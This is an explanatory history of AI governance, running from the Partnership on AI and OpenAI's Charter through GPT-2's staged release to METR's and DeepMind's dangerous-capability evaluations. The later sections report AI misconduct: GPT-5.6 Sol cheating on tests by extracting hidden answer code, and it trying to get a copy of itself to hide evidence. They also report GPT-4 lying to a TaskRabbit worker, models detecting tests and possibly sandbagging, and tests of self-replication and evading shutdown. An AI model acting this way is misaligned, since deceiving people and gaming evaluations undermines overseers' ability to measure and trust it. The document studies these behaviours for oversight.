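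Partnership on AI's *Tenets* include working to make AI research and technology "robust, reliable, trustworthy" and opposing uses of AI that would violate human rights. But the two co-chairs, Suleyman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, told journalists that the Partnership was not a regulator and would not punish members that broke its principles. Quartz concluded that the Partnership was only a forum for sharing information, not a form of self-government.

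It is hard to prove that a company has broken principles this broad. A company can release almost any product and still say that it is working towards reliable AI. But if it promises to test each new model before release, outsiders can at least ask to see the test. Brundage and colleagues had this problem in mind when they asked how ethical standards that companies sign could be more than "technological 'greenwash'", a show of responsibility with little substance.

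OpenAI's 2018 Charter was more specific, promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI. OpenAI published most of its research at the time, but it predicted in the Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It did later publish less, though safety may not have been the only reason, because secrecy also keeps a company's methods from its competitors. Two months before the Charter, Brundage and colleagues had warned companies against using fears of misuse as an excuse to keep research secret for competitive reasons.

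Eight years later, OpenAI's chief executive set out principles that did not include the promise to help a rival. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He did not say what would start such a period, whereas the Charter had suggested a typical trigger for its promise. He promised that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles changed.

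### Government approval before sale

In March 2016, a few months before the Partnership began, the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed giving the decision to the government. His essay *An FDA For Algorithms* (Tutt, 2016) begins with a Google self-driving car that had hit a bus in California the month before. It was apparently the first accident that one of Google's cars had caused, and the company's engineers were not sure how much the car was to blame.

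In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) argued that criminal law and lawsuits for damages would be unable to handle such problems. He wanted a federal agency to approve certain classes of new algorithm before developers could sell or distribute them, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with new medicines. Tutt compared complex medicines to "black-box" algorithms, whose inner workings are hard to see. Doctors may not know exactly how a drug works, but they can still learn from trials whether it is safe, and an agency might learn about an algorithm in a similar way.

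Tutt's agency would do some of the same work as today's government AI institutes, but it could also keep a product off the market, which is further than most governments have gone. His idea gained new supporters in 2023, when the emeritus professor Gary Marcus and others called for an FDA-like system for AI that companies deploy on a large scale.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, later warned that an agency of this kind could lead to "check-box certification", where companies meet formal requirements without necessarily making their products safer. Such an agency might also distract officials from enforcing existing laws and give companies a chance to gain influence over their regulator. Check-box certification may be a greater danger when companies test themselves, because a company that writes its own requirements can choose ones it already knows how to meet.

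### Scores for foresight

The scores below follow the three levels of foresight. A document gets 1 for a question or partial idea that leads towards the instrument, 2 for the instrument itself, 3 for the expectation that it would become central, and 0 for none of these. Clark's testimony to Congress is included because he proposed a government agency to measure AI.

No document gets a 3. Leung came closest because she wanted companies to lead, but she was giving advice, and people often recommend things they do not expect to happen. Tutt's proposal for an agency was also advice. Brundage and colleagues wrote that risk assessment before publication would be "vital", but this too was a judgement about what people would need.

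Some of the other scores are debatable. Brundage and colleagues get a 2 for company frameworks because they described developers deciding how much to release based on how dangerous a capability is. A stricter judge would give them a 1 because they did not ask companies to publish their thresholds in advance. The scores probably also make the period look more far-sighted than it was, because anyone searching old documents today knows which policies to look for.

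| Document | Company safety frameworks | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Voluntary commitments | Government AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutt, 2016–2017 | 0: left the decision to the state | 2: wanted a review for danger before sale | 0: wanted binding approval | 2: proposed an agency to review algorithms, with power to block them |
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | 1: shared best practices, but no thresholds | 0: no tests | 2: public principles with no penalty for breach | 0: no government body |
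| Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | 2: let a capability's danger decide how much to release | 2: recommended red teaming and suggested measuring the skill that attacks require | 2: suggested ethical standards for companies to sign | 1: asked which government departments should be responsible |
| OpenAI's Charter, April 2018 | 1: a trigger for company action, but based on a rival's progress | 0: no test to show when the trigger applies | 2: a public promise with no penalty for breach | 0: no role for a state tester |
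| Clark's testimony, April 2018 | 1: wanted norms for developers before laws | 1: wanted to measure AI, but mainly its progress and economic effects | 1: wanted companies and policymakers to agree on norms | 2: proposed one agency, perhaps NIST, to measure AI |
| Dafoe's agenda, August 2018 | 1: asked why company self-governance succeeds or fails | 1: asked which capabilities to track | 1: suggested studying rules that companies share across borders | 1: proposed an international agency for safety standards |
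| Leung's talk, 2018 | 1: wanted labs to lead, but described no thresholds | 1: counted common measurements as part of governance | 2: wanted governance to start with voluntary company schemes | 0: thought governments lacked the expertise |

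## How advanced AI came to be built by a few companies, 2019 to 2022

Leung's 2018 case for company leadership rested partly on her claim that private labs made most AI breakthroughs. Companies' lead grew much larger over the next four years. In about 2012, a graduate student had trained AlexNet, one of the largest AI models of its day, on a desktop computer for a few thousand dollars. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) listed the biggest language models announced since 2020, and all of them came from companies.

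### Scaling laws

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to make predictions, and "loss" measures how bad those predictions are. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported results from many models, the largest about two million times the size of the smallest. Loss fell along a smooth curve as parameters, training text and computing power increased. Other design choices, such as how many layers a model had, made little difference.

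If a model has enough text to learn from, its loss is proportional to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5 percent. Cutting it by about 40 percent takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many parameters, along with well over a hundred times as much text.

These returns are poor but dependable, which matters to investors. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, argued that scaling laws "de-risk" large models because a company can estimate both the cost and the overall performance of a model before paying for it. Most research projects offer no such estimate. Still, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local pattern in the data and not a universal theorem, and in 2020 nobody could be sure that the curve would continue for models a hundred times larger.

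### The cost of training and who paid for it

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of training the leading models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. This cost included energy and the value that chips lose during training. They put the hardware cost of developing a model, including experiments, at $4 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and $90 million for GPT-4 in 2023. The number of people credited rose from 25 to 284 between the two models.

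Cottier and colleagues estimate that buying the chips for GPT-4 outright would have cost about $800 million. That is more than 15 times OpenAI's total spending in 2018. By 2020 OpenAI had a for-profit arm as well as a non-profit one. That May, according to TechTalks, Microsoft announced that it had built one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers exclusively for OpenAI. In September OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

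Cottier and colleagues expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Growth may have been slower. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts data from the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026, which show the most expensive run costing roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Under the earlier trend, it would have cost about eighteen times as much. But in November 2026 Epoch AI itself estimated that training costs were growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. All these figures are uncertain, though a university could not afford to compete under any of them.

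Governments could have afforded to train large AI models in 2022. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that training a model like GPT-3 cost between $1 million and $10 million, while the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had cost $5 billion to build. High costs explain why universities fell behind, but not why governments left the work to companies. Companies expected to earn money from the models, and they employed engineers who could run training on thousands of chips. Ganguli and colleagues wanted governments to pay for computing power for academics and to hire technical staff who might otherwise go to industry.

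Within two years of GPT-3, companies in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea had announced models of similar size, but the group was still small enough for governments to watch. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators can find out who is preparing one. He warns that developers might turn to methods that depend less on size, which could allow many more companies to compete. So far, the cost of entry has probably not fallen, since the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

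### Abilities that developers found after training

A scaling law predicts a model's average performance over a huge range of text, but not which particular tasks it can do. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. In their clearest example, adding two three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8 percent of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80 percent of the time.

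Part of this jump may come from how answers are scored. An answer counts as wrong if any digit is wrong, so a model that gets each of three digits right 43 percent of the time will get the whole answer right only 8 percent of the time. At 93 percent per digit, it will get the whole answer right 80 percent of the time. The underlying skill may therefore grow more steadily than the scores do. This does little to reduce the safety concern, because instructions for a cyberattack may also be useless until every step is right.

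Developers may also not think to look for an ability that a model has. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked which would reoffend. Their largest model was right 63 percent of the time, close to the 66 percent of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program for criminal cases. Nobody had designed the model for this, and the researchers thought nobody should use it this way. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend 2.21 times as often as it did for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

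General-purpose models made testing necessary. DeepMind knew what AlphaGo could do because it had built it only to play Go, but the developer of a language model has to discover the model's abilities after training it. A test reveals only the abilities that somebody thought to test for. Ganguli and colleagues wanted developers to red-team their models before release and researchers to build tools that search for unexpected abilities. Formal tests for dangerous capabilities followed from 2023.

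Companies that built general-purpose models also held most of the knowledge a regulator would need. In early 2022, the language models that anyone could download for free had at most 20 billion parameters, while companies had built models with more than 500 billion. Outsiders could usually study the larger models only through a service the company controlled.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any opening with several plausible paragraphs, though even on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam, so it withheld the full model and released a version less than a tenth of the size.

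OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and said it might be wrong. The decision resembled the pre-publication risk assessment that *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had suggested a year earlier. Brundage, Clark and Amodei co-wrote that report and also signed the GPT-2 announcement, and Dafoe commented on drafts of the announcement. OpenAI also asked governments to measure the progress of AI capabilities more systematically, as Clark had asked Congress to do.

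OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases it looked for signs of harm and gave outside researchers access to the larger versions under legal agreements. For example, a team at Cornell studied how easily the model's text fooled people, and one at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that people on public forums had discussed misusing GPT-2, but that almost nobody seemed to be doing it. The researchers could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

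It is hard to tell from this whether the delay helped. Misuse could have been low because nine months of preparation had worked, or because GPT-2 had never been very dangerous. Many academics at the time suspected that it wasn't very dangerous. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction from language researchers, some of whom thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity.

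A company can keep a capability from the public only until a less cautious developer matches it, which limited how long OpenAI's caution could matter. A student in Munich reproduced GPT-2 and decided not to publish it after talking to researchers, but students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. OpenAI released its second version in May partly because many others could already train a model as capable.

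Yet some competitors also chose to be cautious, though no law required it. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of a similar model, and the AI company Hugging Face decided against releasing a large model based on GPT-2, as OpenAI noted in its six-month follow-up. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) still counts staged release among the options experts recommend, but it also gives an example of the method failing. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before publishing the model itself, but the model leaked after 12 days.

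### Controlled access to GPT-3

In June 2020, OpenAI chose central access licensing for GPT-3, an approach the 2018 misuse report had discussed. Customers had to pass a review before launching an application. OpenAI asked how risky the application was, who would use it and how freely those users could generate text. OpenAI said it would cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or deception.

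OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The income would pay for research, smaller businesses could use a model they could not afford to run, and OpenAI could respond to misuse. OpenAI could not take back a GPT-2 release, but it could start GPT-3 with a few approved customers, watch what they did, and change the rules.

OpenAI's review did not always confine GPT-3 to the narrow use it had approved. The makers of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game, had adapted the model for role-playing, but Ganguli and colleagues recount that players learned to steer the game onto any subject they liked, which gave them close to full use of the model.

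Neither release shows that a company will give up much for safety. GPT-2 was not for sale, so delaying it cost OpenAI little income. GPT-3 was OpenAI's first commercial product (Vanian, 2020, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*). Keeping the model on OpenAI's own computers was a safety measure, but it also let OpenAI charge for the model, so any company would have had good commercial reasons to do the same.

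### Proposals from 2020 to 2022

Researchers were meanwhile looking for ways to check what companies said about themselves. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) noted that more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but that outsiders could seldom tell whether the organisations followed them. Its 59 authors, including Leung, Dafoe and Clark, did not necessarily all agree with everything in it. The paper said developers should make "verifiable claims", statements specific enough for evidence to count for or against them. It argued that people trust an aircraft manufacturer because laws, inspectors and technical standards support its promises.

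Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations, including that developers use red teaming, pay outsiders who discover bias or safety flaws, and share information about accidents. They also said at least one lab should measure in detail how much computing power a project uses, which could help outsiders check what a company is doing with its chips. Another recommendation concerned independent auditors, who could examine confidential information and report whether a company's claims were true without revealing its secrets.

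They hoped such checks would also make competition safer, because companies that could prove their caution to each other would have less reason to skimp on safety than the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. The checks can do this only if they cover the precautions that matter, since a company could pass an audit of its privacy protections while rushing its safety tests.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) developed a theory of arrangements like the one for GPT-3. It starts from the idea that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use without a copy. Publishing only part of the information rarely works. Researchers at Microsoft, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT said offensive things, published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not use the chatbot unless they found substitute code online, which gave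 them full use of it.

Structured access instead lets people use a model under two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification controls stop users from changing or copying it, because anyone with a copy could retrain it to remove the safeguards. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as an example of structured access because its smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at harmful tasks, and anyone who downloaded them could alter them.

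Structured access raises the same worry about concentrated power as central access licensing. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could decide who gets access, and that publishing a model would not share power as widely as people assume. Each user would be free to use the model but would have no say over how others used it, and some technology mainly helps people who are already powerful. For example, an employee who can download workplace surveillance software still cannot use it on their boss. These are fair points against publishing everything, but in 2022 almost no outside bodies existed to decide who got access, so in practice the company decided.

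OpenAI had chosen its own partners for GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report from Stanford, recommends that outsiders audit a model during a staged release and that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their access if they published unflattering results.

### Where the agenda writers went

By this time several people who had written about AI governance in 2018 were working for AI companies. Brundage had joined OpenAI by the time it announced GPT-2. Clark and Amodei left OpenAI for Anthropic. Leung, who had argued that companies should lead, joined OpenAI and became its governance lead in June 2022. She became chief technology officer of the British government's AI institute in October 2023, according to BusinessCloud, and has since become the Prime Minister's AI adviser as well.

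In 2021 Dafoe left the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had grown out of his Oxford group, to join DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had already been informally advising the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, but could do more from inside the company, where he would understand the decisions they faced. He thought that a few individuals often matter a great deal at turning points in history, and that these two were unusually careful and wise. His team at what is now Google DeepMind studies dangerous capabilities, and its work led to Google's safety framework.

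Hogarth, the investor who had predicted AI nationalism, led the British government's AI taskforce in 2023 and now chairs the UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce.

These moves brought people who had thought about governance for years close to the decisions. They also left fewer experienced people free to criticise the companies, and gave those who moved a personal stake in the success of company self-governance. Dafoe's high opinion of DeepMind's founders may well be right, but he was working for DeepMind when he gave it.

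### Whether the field had policies to propose

Some people in the field have since said that it had few concrete policies to offer governments before about 2023. One recalled an acquaintance who was gaining influence in government but left to do research, because there was nothing specific to ask for. They disagree about what changed. Some think years of research finally produced usable ideas. Others think researchers shared ideas they already had after ChatGPT and GPT-4 led officials to ask for suggestions.

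The proposals of 2020 to 2022 are evidence against the broadest version of this view, and so are Tutt's plan for a federal agency and Clark's plan for the government to measure AI. But most of the proposals from 2020 to 2022 were addressed to companies. Of the ten recommendations in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, only one explicitly mentions government, and it is to fund computing power for academics. Shevlane wrote mainly about what developers could do, and mentioned regulation as a possible way to support it.

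Many of the proposals were also not ready for a legislature to pass. Brundage and colleagues asked for a task force to study how audits might work and who would pay for them, rather than a law requiring audits. Ganguli and colleagues wanted governments to monitor what AI systems could do, but did not say which agency should do it or how it should respond to alarming findings. This caution was reasonable, because nobody had established how to audit a language model. But it left governments with few proposals they could enact, whereas companies by 2022 had detailed advice on attacking their own models, releasing them gradually and controlling access. Even that advice did not specify how dangerous a model would have to be before a company should refuse to release it.

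## Dangerous-capability evaluations, from 2023

A dangerous-capability evaluation is research on its own, but it becomes a policy tool when someone has decided in advance how to respond to the result. For example, if a company has promised to withhold any model that scores above a certain level until it has better safeguards, a high score can delay a product.

### One test from start to finish

A well-documented recent case is the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. Testers begin with a threat scenario, an account of how a model could lead to disaster. In this case, the scenario was an AI that does AI research without people, so that each model helps build a better one faster than anyone can check that it is safe. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for this kind of self-improvement. Testers cannot safely stage the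 disaster, so they look for an ability it would require. METR tested whether the model could finish long technical tasks on its own.

METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check whether it was done successfully. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as a four-hour task. These human baseline times are probably too long, because the professionals are new to each project.

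The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to bring out a model's full ability. A language model only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results. Staff try out scaffolds on a few practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. People check any runs that look like cheating. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

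METR turns the results into a time horizon, the length of task that the model would complete half the time. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls with task length. If *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1, the model would complete 80 percent of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. The hours describe how hard the tasks are for people, and the AI usually works several times faster.

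GPT-5.6 Sol made this calculation very uncertain by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

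| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, relying on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This was a reasonable judgement, but it was an expert's opinion that made little use of the score meant to inform it.

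The final decision on release was OpenAI's. METR could not delay the release, and OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that depended on secret information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Other companies also make this decision themselves. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude Opus 4.5 with its "AI Safety Level 3" safeguards and wrote that its test results had informed the choice.

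### From GPT-4 to the first published suite

METR began as ARC Evals, a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In early 2023 OpenAI gave the team access to GPT-4 before release. The team wanted to know whether the model could survive and spread without human help, by copying itself to new computers, acquiring money and avoiding shutdown.

The testers connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. They then tested it on parts of the larger problem, including tricking a particular person into giving up a password, setting up a language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on its current server. OpenAI's system card, the safety document released with GPT-4, reported that the model was ineffective at replicating and acquiring resources on its own.

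In one famous episode, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and it messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit for help. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. This was good evidence that the model could invent a useful lie, but much weaker evidence that it could carry out a scheme, because the testers had operated the website on its behalf.

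The test also had a gap that mattered for policy, because its reassuring result applied to a somewhat weaker system than the one the public received. The team used early versions of GPT-4 and did not train them further on the tasks, while the version OpenAI released could handle longer texts.

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* set out how such tests should fit into a company's decisions. Its lead author was Toby Shevlane, who had developed the theory of structured access the year before. His co-authors included Dafoe, Leung and Clark, who had all written about AI governance in 2018.

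Shevlane and his co-authors distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would tend to. They listed nine abilities to test for, including hacking, deception, acquiring weapons and building other AI systems. They recommended that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it had harmful goals of its own. Testers could then warn of the danger without proving that anyone intended harm. Developers would use the results to decide whether to continue training, whether to release the model and how strongly to protect it from theft.

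Google DeepMind published its first full set of such tests in March 2024, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Mary Phuong and her colleagues tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (spreading without human help) and reasoning about themselves. For persuasion, volunteers talked to a model that was set up, without their knowledge, to get them to do something, such as click a suspicious link. For cybersecurity, the model had to break into practice systems and find hidden text.

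When a model always fails a task, its score of zero does not show how close it came to succeeding. The researchers therefore split tasks into milestones, and in some tests had a human expert choose the best of several suggestions from the model at each step. Choosing one of eight suggestions gives the model 3 bits of information, because 2³ = 8. A model that needs 5 bits of help to finish a task is closer to doing it alone than one that needs 50.

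Phuong and her colleagues found no strong dangerous capabilities, but they did find early warning signs. The models did best at persuasion and deception. The result soon became outdated as models improved, but the method lasted longer, because measuring how close a model is to a dangerous ability can give a company time to prepare safeguards.

METR's record also shows how much outside testing depends on the companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without their developers' involvement. METR takes no payment for its work with developers, but it does accept access to models and free use of them.

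### Whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory

Testing a model by itself cannot show how much it helps a person. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon already has search engines and videos, so evaluations need to measure the extra ability AI gives them, which researchers call uplift.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety filters that companies normally use to block dangerous requests.

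Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working alone in a real laboratory. They had no instructions and had to choose the right materials from a list that included wrong ones. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Together, these tasks represented the work needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

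Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the work, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

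Hong and colleagues combined data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (success less likely with AI) to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because they planned the analysis only after seeing the results. Still, the upper end suggests that these models did not make the average beginner many times more successful.

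The trial cannot rule out a moderate effect on completing the whole sequence. The researchers had assumed beforehand that about 19 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also did not use AI very well. Two in five never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A determined attacker might use AI better, but would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out.

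This is good evidence that written biology tests exaggerated what AI could do for beginners in mid-2025. Such tests are much easier to run. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* had a total of 57 beginners work on eight sets of computer-based tasks, five of them multiple-choice. A model that can pick the right answer may still be unable to explain to a beginner why their cells are dying.

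Companies could also reasonably respond to the trial by keeping the safeguards that several of them added in 2025, when they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. A result of "probably modest on average" does not rule this out either, and it concerns models more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warned against using it as an estimate of the worst case. An eight-week trial takes longer than many companies wait between releases, so results from the most realistic tests are likely to apply to models that newer ones have already surpassed.

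### Measuring models that improve quickly

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest results in November. METR's original graph had shown time horizons doubling every four months, a pace of eightfold growth a year. The update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

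METR needed the new tasks because models had nearly saturated the old ones. A test is saturated when a model can do almost everything in it, so it can no longer separate a strong model from a much stronger one. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 as an example. METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

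Harder tests take longer to make as well as to run. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, a model with a 16-hour horizon will be followed a year later by one with a 128-hour horizon, and testers will need tasks about that long. A single attempt at one of these tasks would take a skilled professional more than three working weeks, and METR needs several people's times to get a good baseline. A company can also train on a kind of task once it becomes a well-known measure of progress, so testers may have to keep their best tasks secret.

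Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the two sets measured somewhat different things. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But including people's failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error in the human completion times could more than double or halve those horizons.

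This is awkward for policy because a capability threshold depends on how capable a particular model is, while the more reliable number measures how fast models are improving. If a company set its threshold at 30 hours, a model could be on either side of it depending on how the testers accounted for people who gave up.

Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady trend on METR's graph could hide periods when progress was easier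 or harder than it looked.

Time horizons are also a poor guide to how well models do work that a computer cannot mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were improving. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

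The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the popular graphs badly overstate what AI can do at work. He compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own employees' use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the time horizons projected from test scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios are mainly evidence against extending METR's trend, since the horizons Naam used were themselves estimated from other tests. They are still a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to replace an employee for 12 hours. METR gives a similar warning about its own measurements, because real work is messier than its tests and depends on knowledge of a particular project.

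### Looking inside the company

In autumn 2026, METR tried to answer the question about AI research more directly by studying a company instead of a model. It investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets when its models improve twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

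According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR found that progress over the previous year had been about twice as fast as the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thought the company already had. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the confidential version.

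Cotra also argued that doubling the overall pace of progress would require staff to work much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods, so if computing power does not grow faster, better methods must arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as staff. In a simple model that weights the two equally, staff would need to work four to nine times as fast (the square of the previous figure). She raised this to about ten because easy ideas run out. The estimate is very uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, a threshold that sounds like an early warning would be reached quite late.

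Readers could check little of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. An investigation like this can use evidence that no test before release would produce, but the public has to trust the investigator far more than it would with a published score.

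### How a test can miss a danger

A test can prove that a model can do something but not that it can't, because a model may fail only because the testers did not draw out its full ability. This problem is called under-elicitation. The early GPT-4 result is open to this objection, since the testers had not trained the model on the tasks and other people might have built a better scaffold.

Testers can also miss an ability by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100 attempts, on average. Testers who run the task 50 times have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who can recognise a good answer and makes 1,000 attempts can expect about ten successes.

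Testers can reduce both problems by working with versions of a model that refuse less, giving it better tools and running it more often. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably for this reason, along with access to the model's raw reasoning. A company can also set its threshold for action below the level of capability it fears, so that a moderate underestimate does no harm, but none of these measures shows how large the underestimate might be.

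A model that can tell it is being tested is harder to evaluate. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations. Such a model might behave well only when observed, or deliberately do badly on a capability test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported cases in which the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

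METR found these discoveries partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and hiding things, it could probably also catch more serious plots. But it said it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because training might have taught the model to avoid detection. METR thought no ordinary test before release could show whether a model had stopped misbehaving or had learned to hide it. It now recommends studying what happens inside companies, including whether their AI agents could get away with serious harm.

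### Whether to test before release

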